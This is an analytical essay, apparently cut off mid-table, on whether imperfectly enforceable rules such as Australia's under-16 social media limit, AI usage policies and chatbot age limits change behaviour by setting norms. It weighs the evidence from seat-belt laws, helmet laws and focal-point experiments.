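# The norm-setting effects of AI safety rules that cannot be fully enforced

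## AI rules that cannot be fully enforced, and the claim that they set norms

Many rules about artificial intelligence are easy to break without anyone noticing. A student can paste a chatbot's paragraph into an essay, and a twelve-year-old can enter a false year of birth. Such rules are *imperfectly enforceable*, meaning that most breaches go undetected or unpunished because detection is hard, no penalty exists or the enforcer lacks the means to act. People who defend these rules usually concede this, but argue that a rule also sets a norm, which can change behaviour where policing cannot.

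The plainest argument that a rule can set norms without being fully enforced comes from the Australian government's defence of its limit on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since 10 December 2025. Three days before the limit began, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded in *Protecting Australian kids from social media harm* (2025) that the process "won't be 100 per cent perfect" but promised that its message would be "100 per cent clear". He compared the limit with the drinking age, which he considered a clear national standard even though teenagers sometimes get hold of a drink. He also said that parents could now point to a national ban instead of having to defend a "family rule". A month earlier, in a *Television interview* with ABC News (2025), he had also cited seat belt laws as an example of laws that show what society expects until people "increasingly voluntarily comply".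 Michelle Rowland, the minister who introduced the bill, had said in the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 second reading speech* (2024) that the aim was "a new normative value in society" that social media is not the defining feature of growing up.

These statements make three different claims. The drinking-age comparison is about approval, meaning what Australians think a fifteen-year-old should be doing. Albanese also told parents that a child kept off social media would no longer be the odd one out, which is a claim about how many children stay off. It holds only if most other children do, or if families believe they do. The seat-belt comparison is about what people do willingly years later. A law could achieve one of these effects without the others. Neither comparison shows what a message does alone, because bars that serve minors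 risk penalties and police fine drivers who don't wear seat belts.

The claim that rules set norms even when they cannot be fully enforced is also hard to test. At the end of July 2026, after a study had found most teenagers still online, iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the government had again compared the social media age limit to drinking-age laws. If the claim is compatible with any amount of disobedience, someone has to say what evidence would count against it.

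### Three kinds of AI rule

People defend several kinds of AI rule in the same way as Australia's social media limit. A *usage policy* is a set of rules from an AI company, employer, school or journal about what people may do with AI, such as a university course's ban on handing in text written by a chatbot. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that an AI company makes without being legally required to. In July 2023, for example, seven American companies, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would test the security of their systems before releasing them.

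Age limits are the third kind, and lawmakers have begun extending them from social media to chatbots. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describes a New York law of October 2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, that builds on the state's earlier law against addictive social media feeds. The new law bars companies from offering minors chatbots with any of twelve categories of unsafe feature, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Providers must use several methods of checking or estimating a user's age, known as *age assurance*, and at least one must work without a government identity document.

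A rule often binds people other than those whose behaviour it is meant to change. A usage policy does bind the user it is meant to change, and a company that makes a voluntary commitment binds itself. Age limits work differently. Australia's binds the platforms, which must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts and face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The news agency Bernama reported that neither children nor their parents face punishment. A platform is not in breach just because one child gets an account. In *Social age limit not to be feared but lauded*, a newspaper article of November 2024, Albanese wrote that the penalties were for companies that make too little effort and allow "systemic breaches". He added that teenagers test every law that applies to them.

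Enforcement falls short for a different reason in each case. Usage policies mostly govern private acts, and a teacher who suspects that a student used a chatbot to write an essay can rarely prove it. An AI company can inspect the traffic on its own servers, but if it lets people download a model, they can copy it and run it on their own machines, where the company cannot monitor them. Age limits depend on checks that children can get round. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that three months into Australia's limit, more than 85 per cent of under-16s in one study were still using restricted platforms. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces no legal penalty unless it has illegally misled customers or investors.

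### What counts as a norm

In *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, the legal economist Robert Cooter (2000) describes a Berkeley, California, ordinance that required owners to clean up after their dogs. He writes that officials never issued a citation, yet the pavements became much cleaner. Residents became more willing to complain to careless owners, and owners took more care because they expected complaints. The example is useful for defining terms, but it is weak evidence that unenforced laws work, because Cooter uses it to illustrate a model.

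A Berkeley dog owner's belief about what other owners do with their dogs' mess is the *descriptive norm*. Her belief about what other people approve or disapprove of is the *injunctive norm*. The two can differ. She may think that everyone disapproves of the mess but that half of owners leave it anyway, and she may be wrong on both points. *Expressive Law and Economics* (Cooter, 1998) draws a related distinction between regularity and obligation, using the example that men take their hats off in a boiler room because they feel like it and in church because they ought to.

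Suppose she starts carrying bags after the council passes the ordinance. The *expressive effect* is the part of that change caused by the ordinance's message rather than by any penalty. *Norm signalling* is the part of the expressive effect that works by changing her beliefs about what others do or approve of. If the council's notice mentions parasites and she picks up the mess to protect toddlers, the message has changed her behaviour without changing her beliefs about her neighbours. The same is true if she complies only because she thinks residents should do as the council decides.

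*Internalisation* goes further, in that the dog owner comes to hold the standard as her own and picks up after her dog even on an empty street at midnight. Cooter describes it as a moral commitment that attaches a psychological penalty to the forbidden act, and he measures it by what a person will give up to obey when obeying brings no advantage. In *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?* he argues that a state can express values and deter people more easily than it can induce them to internalise anything. That matters for the seat-belt comparison because lasting voluntary compliance is Albanese's most ambitious hope.

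The theory behind the claim that such rules set norms is about thirty years old and mostly American. Lawrence Lessig's *The Regulation of Social Meaning*, in the University of Chicago Law Review (1995), examined how governments try to change what an act means to the people who see it. Cass Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, distinguished law's function of "making statements" from its direct control of behaviour, and argued that the statements make most sense as attempts to change norms. He added that legislators should not enact a statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. Cooter (1998) made an economic argument that where a community could settle into either of two stable patterns of behaviour, a law that nobody enforces can tip it from one to the other without changing anyone's values. Where only one stable pattern exists, such a law does modest good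 at best, and none if nobody respects the law. Richard McAdams combined these ideas in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). In a lecture on the book, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, he accepted that people obey because they fear sanctions and respect authority, but added that law also works by giving people a focal point for coordination and by informing them about risks and public attitudes. The economist Eric Rasmusen, comparing McAdams with the more sceptical Frederick Schauer, judged that coercion still seems to dominate, but that coordination, information and expression account for a considerable portion of law. Nadler (2017) objected to treating people as separate individuals who respond to law from outside, and argued that law's effect on a person depends on social influence and on the groups to which that person feels committed.

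### Other reasons why behaviour might change

Cleaner pavements after an ordinance do not show that the ordinance set a norm, because dog owners may be afraid of a fine. *Deterrence* is compliance that comes from the expected penalty, which is the perceived probability of the penalty times its size. An owner who thinks she runs a one-in-200 risk of a $100 fine faces an expected cost of 50 cents each time she leaves the mess. Berkeley's officials never cited anyone, but an owner who did not know that could still have feared a fine, so a law without enforcement can deter for as long as people overestimate the risk.

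An *access barrier* is an obstacle that makes a forbidden act harder, such as a fence that keeps dogs out of a playground. It works even on people whose opinions have not changed. Access barriers are a serious rival explanation to norm-setting in the Australian case. *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, by Albanese and the communications minister, Anika Wells, reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted more than five million under-16 accounts in about six months. A girl who loses her account may spend less time on the app without changing her beliefs about her friends and their parents.

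Behaviour may also have been changing anyway. Cooter himself advises officials to wait before announcing a smoking ban until social conditions are right for it to succeed. This is sensible politics, but if governments legislate when a norm is already shifting, behaviour will tend to improve after the law whether or not the law had any effect. Albanese insisted in his television interview that parents had demanded the age limit and the government had responded. Beside him sat a Year 6 pupil who had drawn up a pledge for under-16s to stay off social media. She had never been allowed to use it, so the limit did not change her behaviour.

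The remaining candidate is norm signalling. Defenders of weakly enforced rules often say that such rules work *mainly* this way, which is a claim about the size of this effect relative to the others. Imagine that the share of dog owners who clean up rises from 40 to 70 per cent after an ordinance, while in a similar town without one it rises from 40 to 52. The ordinance then accounts for 18 percentage points. If 8 of them come from the fence, 4 from fear of fines and 6 from changed beliefs about the neighbours, norm signalling is real and worth having, but the claim is false because the fence has a larger effect.

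In practice, these effects overlap. A fine can make a message more believable, and a message can lead people to apply pressure. *Third-party enforcement* is pressure to comply from anyone other than the official enforcer, such as a bystander, colleague, parent or journalist. It often begins with norm signalling, as when a neighbour complains because the ordinance has convinced her that others will back her up. Australian parents are supposed to apply this kind of pressure. Rowland told parliament that the law would "enable parents to say no". If a father takes away his child's phone because he now thinks other parents approve, norm signalling has changed his behaviour, but the child's has changed because of an access barrier.

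### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test, and the only one that examines the mechanism itself, is to ask people before and after the rule takes effect what they think others do and approve of. If behaviour changes but these beliefs don't, that is strong evidence against norm signalling. If both change, the result is harder to interpret, because the change in behaviour may have caused the change in beliefs. If a fence keeps a playground clean, for example, dog owners will conclude that everyone has become more considerate. To support norm signalling, the beliefs need to change before the behaviour does, and ideally by more than in a comparable place without the rule.

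Behaviour that the rule does not cover can also help show whether it has set a norm. If Berkeley's owners also start cleaning up on a country path outside the city, the city's fines and fences cannot be the direct reason. Australia's law allows a similar test because it regulates having an account but leaves people free to watch without logging in, and the government planned from the outset to exempt messaging services and online games. A fall in logged-out viewing among under-16s would suggest that families had absorbed a wider standard, unless the fall had begun before the law. A rise would be weak evidence either way, because children who lose their accounts may watch logged out instead, and a norm against accounts need not extend to all screen use.

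Repeal removes the penalty and any barrier that exists only because the law requires it. If good behaviour continues after repeal, that suggests a norm or internalisation, though habit would produce the same result, as would shops that kept checking ages out of routine. If behaviour worsens, deterrence or barriers become a more likely explanation for the earlier good behaviour, but people may also have read the repeal as permission.

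A law with no penalty, or with a penalty that officials never apply, comes closest to isolating the effect of the law's message, provided that people know they won't be punished. Even then, barriers or an existing trend could explain a change in behavior. Australia's limit carries no penalty for children, but platforms can be fined, and that threat could reduce children's use even if children don't fear punishment themselves.

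When legislators add a penalty later, researchers can compare the same rule with and without it. Fines cannot explain changes that came before the penalty, unless people believed fines already existed or adjusted early because they expected them. Any jump afterwards is only a rough measure of deterrence, because people also take a new penalty as a sign that the government has become more serious, and because other measures tend to arrive with it. In June 2026, for example, the Australian government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million, and in the same package Albanese and Wells promised the regulator stronger powers to demand evidence. Both measures apply to companies, so even a large response would reveal little about what teenagers think of one another. A better test needs a rule that binds the people whose behaviour it is meant to change, first without a fine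 and later with one.

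## What seat-belt laws did before anyone was fined

Seat-belt laws come closest to testing whether a rule changes behaviour without penalties, which Australia's age limit cannot do. Observers at a junction can count who is wearing a belt, and several governments required belts before they introduced fines. West German drivers had to wear belts from 1 January 1976 but could not be fined until 1 August 1984. In North Carolina, police issued warning tickets before they started fining people.

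### What fear of a fine can explain

Deterrence fits on one line. A driver who thinks only of her comfort and her money buckles up if

*c* < *p* × *F*

where *c* is the cost to her of wearing the belt on one trip, *p* is the probability, as she sees it, that police will fine her if she doesn't, and *F* is the fine.

A hypothetical driver, with invented numbers, illustrates the effect of believing that a fine is likely. Police fine an unbelted driver on one trip in 2,000, and the fine is 40 marks, so her expected fine is 2 pfennigs a trip. If she would pay 5 pfennigs a trip to avoid wearing the belt, she leaves it off, even if the government doubles the fine. But if she believes that police catch one unbelted trip in 200, her expected fine is 20 pfennigs and she buckles up, although the police have changed nothing. The risk also sounds much worse if she thinks in years instead of trips, because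 with 600 unbelted trips a year she has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one fine.

When there is no fine, the right-hand side is zero, so only people for whom *c* is zero or negative buckle up, such as a driver who thinks the belt may save her life. A law without a penalty can therefore work only by changing *c*, for instance by persuading drivers that belts are safe or that passengers will think badly of them for not wearing one, or by making drivers expect a penalty later. The same is nearly true when almost nobody incurs the penalty, as with underage drinking, which very rarely leads to arrest.

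### West Germany's eight years without a fine

In the usual account of the West German case, given in heise online's *40 years ago*, belt use stagnated at 60 per cent after the penalty-free law of 1976, then rose above 90 per cent within a year of the DM 40 fine of 1984. How much of the 60 per cent was due to the law depends on how many people already wore belts in 1975.

Quite a lot did. The Bundesregierung's *Unfallverhütungsbericht Straßenverkehr 1977* (1978), the West German government's report on road accidents, includes counts that the federal road research institute made by watching moving traffic. They cover drivers of cars fitted with belts:

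| | Aug 1975 | Nov 1975 | Jan 1976 | Oct 1976 | Sept 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 68% | 70% | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| Rural roads | 44% | 46% | 73% | 54% | 56% |
| Towns | 25% | 30% | 45% | 36% | 41% |

Most drivers on motorways were already wearing belts, so the law could raise use there only a little. On rural roads, use rose by 27 percentage points between November 1975 and January 1976, but 19 of those points had been lost by October. From November to October, use rose by 7 points on motorways, 8 on rural roads and 6 in towns. August is arguably a fairer starting point, because the government issued the regulation in late November and some drivers may have started wearing belts early. Measured from August, the gains are 9, 10 and 11 points. With either starting point, the gain that remained in October was far smaller than the 60 per cent figure suggests.

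The counts may slightly understate these gains. The government was also making owners fit belts in older cars, and the share of cars in town traffic with belts rose from 74 per cent in November to 89 per cent the following October. People who fitted belts because they had to were probably less keen to wear them than those who already had them, so the later counts include more reluctant drivers.

The German figures contain one good piece of evidence for an expressive effect. The transport ministry spent more than 13 million marks on belt campaigns in 1974 and 1975, and in that time use in towns rose from 22 per cent to 25 by August 1975 and 30 by November. Within weeks of the legal duty taking effect, it reached 45 per cent. Some drivers evidently responded to a legal duty after years of not responding to advertisements, though the federal government gave its campaigns part of the credit.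 Use then fell. The government started advertising again in 1977, on a much smaller budget, and use in towns recovered from 36 to 41 per cent between March and September.

The West German law still carried some sanctions. Courts began to treat an unbelted crash victim as partly to blame and cut the damages accordingly. The government expected this to persuade quite a few drivers but admitted that it could not say how many. A fine was also possible. In May 1976 a British minister told the House of Commons that the West German transport minister could impose penalties by order if they seemed necessary (Hansard, 1976). That minister, Kurt Gscheidle, later said openly that it was up to drivers whether a DM 40 fine came in, according to an old magazine report in the motoring archive Zwischengas. In that report, 49 per cent of drivers wore belts in towns. In another report in the archive, just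 over 35 per cent of all people in cars wore them in towns by the end of 1981. Perhaps drivers had stopped believing the threat, although some of the fall may come from counting passengers as well as drivers.

Seat-belt use in towns rose from 47 to 91 per cent within a year of the fine's introduction, heise online reports. It had been 30 per cent in November 1975, so 17 points of the 61-point rise came before the fine. A little over a quarter of the improvement in towns therefore happened under the penalty-free law, with help from campaigns, courts and threats.

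Deterrence should not get all the credit for the other 44 points, because at any plausible rate of police checks, a 40-mark fine works out to an expected penalty of a few pfennigs a trip. Drivers may have overestimated how often police checked. Or most of them may have had very little against belts by 1984 and needed only a small incentive. They may also have concluded from the fine that the state was serious this time, an expressive effect of the penalty that the formula does not include.

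### Warning tickets in North Carolina

North Carolina had a shorter period without fines, but researchers measured its effect more carefully. In *Evaluating the North Carolina safety belt wearing law*, Reinfurt, Campbell and colleagues (1990) reported counts made every two months at 72 sites chosen to represent the state's regions, road types and times of day. Belt use rose from 25 per cent before the law to 45 per cent in the warning-ticket phase. It reached 78 per cent once police began issuing fines and later settled at about 64 per cent.

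Belt use rose 53 points between the baseline and the peak, and 20 of those points, or 38 per cent of the gain, came before anyone paid a fine. Measured to the later level of 64 per cent, the gain was 39 points, and the same 20 points made up 51 per cent of it. A defender of weakly enforced rules could fairly quote either share, but both are upper limits on the law's expressive effect once it was in force, because other things contributed to the 20 points. Drivers knew that fines were coming, so it made sense to get used to wearing a belt a month before they began. A warning ticket is also a small punishment, since the driver is pulled over and has to wait and talk to an officer. The 20 points also include any drivers who would have started wearing belts in those months anyway.

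Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, notes that belt use typically starts to climb before a law takes effect, because the press discusses the law and people are confused about its start date. If some of North Carolina's original 25 per cent had started early for these reasons, the 20-point rise leaves out part of the law's effect.

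The San Carlos Apache Reservation in Arizona is a similar case. It brought in a seat-belt law in 2012, and for the first three months its police only warned the unbelted drivers they stopped. *Reducing Motor Vehicle-Related Injuries at an Arizona Indian Reservation* reports belt use of 19.3 per cent in the year before the law, 30.4 per cent during the warnings and 47.0 per cent in 2013, the first full year of enforcement. About 11 points of the 28-point rise, or 40 per cent, came before the fines. An existing trend is unlikely to explain the early gain, because use had stayed below 20 per cent in every year from 2004 to 2010. But observers counted only 237 people during the warning phase, so the true gain could easily have been 5 points or 17. As in North Carolina, police were also stopping drivers during this phase, so the law was not entirely unenforced.

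According to the same answer in Hansard, Norway's belt law came into force in January 1976, and the police had instructions not to prosecute anyone for the first 12 months. Roadside warnings therefore can't explain any rise in belt use that year, but the expectation of a fine still could, since by November prosecutions could begin within weeks. West Germany had no such date, so its law is a purer test of whether a message changes behavior without the threat of a fine. Its lasting gains in the first year were smaller than North Carolina's.

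The warnings also reduced injuries and deaths by less than the increase in belt use would suggest. Reinfurt and colleagues found that serious injuries fell by 5.4 per cent in the warning phase and that deaths among the people covered by the law did not change. After fines began, serious injuries fell by 14.6 per cent and deaths by 11.6 per cent, or by their estimate 131 lives a year.

Evans's explanation is *selective recruitment*, meaning that careful drivers are the first to wear belts. By his figures, when 14 per cent of Michigan drivers wore belts, unbelted drivers were 53 per cent more likely to crash than belted ones. His formula allows for this difference. Applied to North Carolina, it predicts about 7 per cent fewer driver deaths for the rise in belt use from 25 to 45 per cent, and about 16 per cent fewer for the rise from 45 to 78. It therefore predicts that each additional point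 of belt use prevents roughly 40 per cent more deaths in the phase with fines, because the people who start wearing belts then are worse drivers. The actual reductions were smaller than predicted in both phases but followed the same pattern. If this pattern holds generally, counting the people who comply with an unenforced rule will overstate how much harm it prevents.

### Laws with the same duty and different odds of a fine

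American belt laws allow a different comparison. Under a *primary* law, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under a *secondary* law, they can issue a ticket for it only if they stopped the car for another reason, such as speeding. Both kinds of law impose the same duty and provide the same evidence, if any, of what people's neighbours think, but *p* is much smaller under a secondary law.

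In *Safety Belt Use Laws*, Winnicki (1995) analysed belt use among people killed in crashes across the United States from 1983 to 1994. He estimated that passing a law of any kind raised use in this group by at least 25 per cent, and that primary enforcement added at least 15 per cent more. Each additional dollar in fines was associated with about 0.8 per cent higher use. Both terms on the right-hand side of the formula therefore seem to matter. However, the 25 per cent cannot be attributed to the law's message alone, because most secondary laws also carry fines. States that passed strict laws may also have had drivers who were more willing to wear belts, although some of Winnicki's models adjust for differences such as income and education.

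One practical reason to study people killed in crashes was that survivors sometimes told the police they had worn a belt when they had not, presumably to avoid a ticket. Winnicki cites earlier work that called this the "lie factor", and it became worse as belt laws spread. A penalty can raise reported compliance faster than actual compliance, which is a good reason to prefer roadside counts to surveys.

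Elmira, New York, shows the effect of changing *p* without changing the law. Police there ran a highly visible campaign of belt checks in the mid-1980s, and use rose from 49 to 77 per cent, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, a history of the federal road safety agency's efforts to promote belts. Persuasion without a law had achieved little, according to the same history. A Michigan campaign that spent nearly a million dollars on advertising raised use by 4 or 5 points. The best documented result from any such campaign was in Sweden, where use reached 36 per cent after three years. Access barriers did better than persuasion in some 1974 American cars, which would not start until the driver had buckled up. Use in some of those models was 60 per cent or more, against about 28 per cent in some 1973 models that only buzzed and flashed.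 Drivers hated the barrier, and Congress scrapped the requirement in 1974.

Deterrence can't explain all compliance with seat-belt laws, though the evidence so far favours it. The best counterexample comes from 1985, when Illinois and Yugoslavia both began to require belts. Hayden, in *Cultural Context and the Impact of Traffic Safety Legislation*, found that the Illinois police barely enforced the law and that opponents fought it in court, while Yugoslavia enforced its law strictly and nobody challenged it. Compliance was much greater in Illinois. Hayden's title suggests culture as the explanation. With only two places to compare, it is hard to say which of their many differences was responsible, but if compliance depended only on the expected fine, it should have been greater in Yugoslavia.

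### Japan's bicycle helmets

Japan's bicycle helmet law demands even less than West Germany's seat-belt law did. Since April 2023, every cyclist in Japan has had a legal duty to "make an effort" to wear a helmet, with no penalty for those who don't. In the National Police Agency's survey of July 2023, 13.5 per cent of cyclists wore helmets, and a year later 17 per cent did. Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, also has no penalties.

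Helmet use varies widely around the average. In 2024 about 69 per cent of cyclists in Ehime prefecture wore helmets, against under 6 per cent in Osaka, under the same national law. Ehime had started much earlier, and since 2015 its prefectural high schools have required pupils to wear helmets when they cycle to school, where staff can see who arrives without one. The schools are in effect third-party enforcers of the national duty, so Ehime is weak evidence of what the law's message achieves on its own. Osaka's rate gives a better idea of the message's effect when nobody local takes it up.

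### What lasted after the laws had gone

Albanese's comparison with seat belts was about the long run, but Australia's own belt laws worked faster. According to the Transportation Research Board history, belt use across the country rose from just over 20 per cent to about 75 per cent with the laws. Victoria's law came first, in December 1970, and Evans reports that about 75 per cent of drivers there with belts wore them in the first year. These figures show that people complied, but only a repeal could show whether they would have kept wearing belts without the law.

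Massachusetts repealed its seat-belt law within a year. The law took effect in January 1986 with a $15 fine, and students who spoke to The Harvard Crimson had mixed motives from the start. One said she wore a belt both because it improved her chances of survival and because she didn't want a ticket. In November, after a campaign led by a radio host, voters rejected the law by 53 to 47 per cent. *Repeal of the Massachusetts Seat Belt Law* reports that 61 per cent of 1,046 adults surveyed by telephone that summer said they would vote to keep it. When the researchers called back after the vote, 15 per cent of the law's supporters had switched sides, compared with 4 per cent of its opponents. People who had refused the summer survey were also more likely to vote against the law.

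After ten months of a compulsory belt law, a majority in Massachusetts opposed it, which is evidence against the idea that a law quickly determines what people approve of. The state also did not become a leader in voluntary belt use after the repeal. Twenty years later, *Self-reported safety belt use among emergency department patients in Boston, Massachusetts* (Fernandez, Mehta and colleagues, 2006) put use at 63 per cent in the state and 80 per cent nationally, and by then Massachusetts had passed a new, secondary law. But its drivers may have been unusually reluctant all along, so the lag can't be attributed to the repeal. Ten months is also a short time to form a habit.

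Motorcycle helmet laws make a better test of repeal because riders had lived with them for longer. In 1997 Arkansas and Texas stopped requiring most adult riders to wear helmets. In earlier roadside counts, 97 per cent of riders in both states wore them. By May 1998 the share had fallen to 52 per cent in Arkansas and 66 per cent in Texas. In California, about half of riders wore helmets before the state required them in 1992. If Arkansas started at a similar level, almost none of its law's effect lasted a year after repeal.

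Belts may differ from helmets because wearing one can more easily become a *habit*, an action that a familiar situation sets off without a decision, such as reaching for the belt on sitting down behind the wheel. Unlike internalisation, a habit requires no opinion about belts. In the formula, practice makes *c* smaller, and once *c* is close to zero the driver may keep wearing the belt after the fine has gone. This should work well for a belt, which takes two seconds to fasten and is soon forgotten. A helmet is hot, heavy and noticeable for the whole ride, so a rider who dislikes it has a reason to leave it at home every morning.

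The record on seat belts, however, only modestly supports the idea that habit keeps people wearing them. Use in West Germany fell within months of the law, and use in North Carolina fell from 78 to about 64 per cent while the fines were still in force. In the early 1980s American employers and towns tried rewarding people for buckling up, but the gains generally declined after the rewards stopped, according to the Transportation Research Board history. These cases cover only months or a few years. Habit may have a stronger effect over decades, but it is hard to separate from enforcement and reminders. More than 98 per cent of Germans in cars wore belts in 2023, as heise online reports, and nobody disputes the duty any more, but the fine is still in place and new cars alert anyone who forgets.

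One way to tell habit from internalisation is to watch people where the usual trigger is missing or nobody can see them. A driver who only has the habit may forget the belt in the back of a taxi, and one who only fears a fine may skip it after dark. Winnicki found lower use in rear seats and at night, which is consistent with shallow compliance. But some state laws did not cover rear seats, and more of the people on the road at night take risks anyway.

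The most encouraging evidence for voluntary compliance comes from New Hampshire, which has never required adults to wear seat belts. Insurance Journal's *Seat Belt Usage in Massachusetts Has Grown but Still Lags U.S* (2016) reports that 69.5 per cent of people there wore them in 2016. The national figure was 88.5 per cent, so laws still seem to matter. But the rate was only 73.6 per cent in South Dakota, which has a belt law, and in 1979 no more than about 11 per cent of American drivers wore belts. Most people in New Hampshire started wearing them without any threat from their state. Safety campaigns, warning chimes and child-seat laws encouraged them, however, and belts were compulsory in neighbouring states, so some of this apparently voluntary belt use may have begun with other states' fines.

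## How a rule helps people expect the same thing of one another

A seat belt protects a driver whether or not anyone else wears one, so the West Germans who buckled up before there was a fine had no practical need to match other drivers. But a driver choosing a side of the road wants to use the same side as everyone else, and once she knows which side that is, she needs no threat of a fine to drive on it.

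*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) builds a theory of law on this example. Imagine a country with no custom about which side to drive on. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both stable outcomes, because a driver who switches alone will crash. The government announces that people should drive on the right but attaches no penalty. Each driver hears this, knows that the others have heard it too, and keeps right because she expects them to. Driving on the right has become a *focal point*, a stable outcome that people choose over other stable outcomes because something public draws attention to it.

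An announcement with no force behind it can change what drivers expect, though it is not obvious why. Strictly, each driver must expect the others to keep right, expect them to expect her to, and so on without end, but in practice people manage with much less. The economist Thomas Schelling, who came up with the idea of focal points, asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged it. More than half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon. In a later experiment that McAdams cites, 35 per cent of people said "rose" when they could name any flower, but 67 per cent did when matching an unseen partner earned them more money. Many of them must have thought of another flower and then worked out what most people would say. Outside advice helps even more. When experimenters recommended one of three equally good options, coordination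 rose from 40 to 98 per cent.

A person can coordinate others without having authority over them. In one of Schelling's examples, the lights fail at a busy junction and a bystander starts directing traffic. A driver who sees him wave the cross traffic through has a good reason to stop, whatever she thinks of him, because the other drivers have seen him too and will expect her to stop. If rules can work this way, people can have a reason to follow them without fearing punishment or respecting the rule-maker.

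According to *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008), a rule can coordinate people without enforcement only if they know it, understand it in the same way, and are not pulled towards another outcome by a stronger custom. Gulati, in *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's later book, describes his hometown in India, where drivers treat stop signs as suggestions. Someone who did stop would probably cause an accident, because nobody would expect it. People must also have something to coordinate, and many AI rules may not meet this condition.

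### Two companies and a longer test

Suppose two AI companies each have a new model ready and can either ship it now or test it for three more months. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company, counting everything it cares about. The numbers are the same for its rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 4 | 0 |
| Company ships | 3 | 2 |

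Both companies testing is stable, and so is both shipping. Let *q* be the chance, as the company sees it, that its rival will test. Testing is then worth 4*q* on average, and shipping is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The company tests if

4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* ≥ 2/3

If a company thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its rival will test, testing is worth 2 and shipping 2.5, so it ships. Suppose the government then publishes a rule that both companies should test for three months, with no penalty for ignoring it. If the company's estimate rises to 0.7, testing is worth 2.8 and shipping 2.7, so it tests, even though its view of safety hasn't changed. If the rival reasons in the same way, each company ends up with 4 instead of 2.

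A larger change in belief could have had no effect. If the rule had raised the estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, the company would still have shipped, so showing that a rule changed expectations does not show that it changed behaviour. The government also has to publish the rule. If it wrote to each company privately, neither would know that its rival had received the same letter. The rule must also be specific. The 2023 promises to the White House to test before release, for example, set no length of time for testing, so a company could expect its rival to keep the promise and still not know how long to wait.

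Suppose instead that a company that ships alone gets 5 rather than 3, perhaps because it wins customers who never switch back. Testing is still worth 4*q*, but shipping is now worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* for every possible value of *q*. Even a company that is certain its rival will test does better by shipping. Both therefore ship and get 2, although each would get 4 if both tested. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the message alone can't solve it.

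If shipping alone is worth 3, the companies have a *coordination problem*, in which each wants to test as long as the other does. If it is worth 5, they have a *conflict of interest*, in which each wants to ship while the other tests. The dividing line is 4, the value of testing together. At 3.5, a company must be 80 per cent sure that its rival will test before it will test too, and above 4 no degree of confidence is enough. One company with a conflict of interest can also keep both from testing. If shipping alone is worth 5 to one and 3 to the other, the first will ship regardless, and the second, knowing this, will ship too.

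A fine can turn the conflict back into a coordination problem even if it is too small to work alone. Suppose that any company that ships early faces an expected fine of 1.4. Shipping is then worth 0.6 + 3*q*, and the company tests if *q* is at least 0.6, so it still ships if its estimate is 0.5 but tests if its estimate is 0.7. Neither the message nor the fine would have been enough alone, which makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to norm signalling.

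### Parents, and people alone with a chatbot

The same test works for other AI rules: would this person act differently if she expected other people to comply?

Suppose a mother is deciding whether to let her twelve-year-old daughter use an app. She rates the harm from the app at 3, and the harm from being left out at 10 times the share of her daughter's friends who use it. If she thinks half of them do, the harm from being left out is 5, so she allows the app. If she thinks only a fifth do, that harm is 2, so she refuses. An age limit that changes her estimate from a half to a fifth changes her decision, even if nobody enforces it. The friends' parents may also have been giving in because other parents did. Albanese's argument about the odd one out depends on parents reasoning in this way.

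Expectations about other families won't sway a father who thinks the app is harmless, or one who would refuse it whatever other families did. Surveys would be needed to show how many parents fall in between. The mother may also revise her new estimate of how many classmates have accounts. If nearly all of them still do, as the Australian study of under-16s three months into the limit would suggest, her daughter will tell her and the estimate will go back up. A handful of parents who know one another might keep a shared expectation better than a whole country, because they can check what the others are doing.

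An employee who drafts a report with a chatbot at home, against her employer's policy, has much less need to coordinate with her colleagues, because she saves two hours whether or not they obey. The policy may still affect her because she respects her employer or would be ashamed if a colleague found out, but it can't work as a focal point. If she is competing with them for promotion, their obedience may even give her more reason to cheat, since only she would save the time. Her position is then like that of the company that gets 5 for shipping alone.

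Some solitary users do care how others behave. A student may be willing to write her own essays but hate the idea of being the only one in her class who does. A ban that the others seem likely to follow could persuade her to write her own, although she has few ways of finding out whether they follow it.

### What happened in the experiments

The companies with a coordination problem agree on the best outcome, but in a legal dispute one side usually loses, and it is less clear why the loser would go along with a mere message. McAdams and Nadler tested this with a Hawk/Dove game in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003; journal version 2005). Each player chose to insist (Hawk) or give way (Dove) without knowing the opponent's choice. Two Doves got $1 each. A Hawk got $2 against a Dove, who got nothing, and two Hawks lost $1 each. Each player would therefore like to be the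 only Hawk, but giving way to a Hawk is better than fighting one.

Of the 103 students who took part, 95 played about nine rounds for real money, each time against a different anonymous opponent. In some sessions, the experimenters used a spinner in view of everyone before each round, and it pointed to one of the two outcomes in which only one player chose Hawk. In others, a fellow student recommended one of these outcomes. The experimenters had chosen this "leader" either at random or for a high score on a quiz about a recent election. They told players to feel free to ignore the message.

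| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader picked by lot | 74% |
| Leader picked by quiz | 76% |

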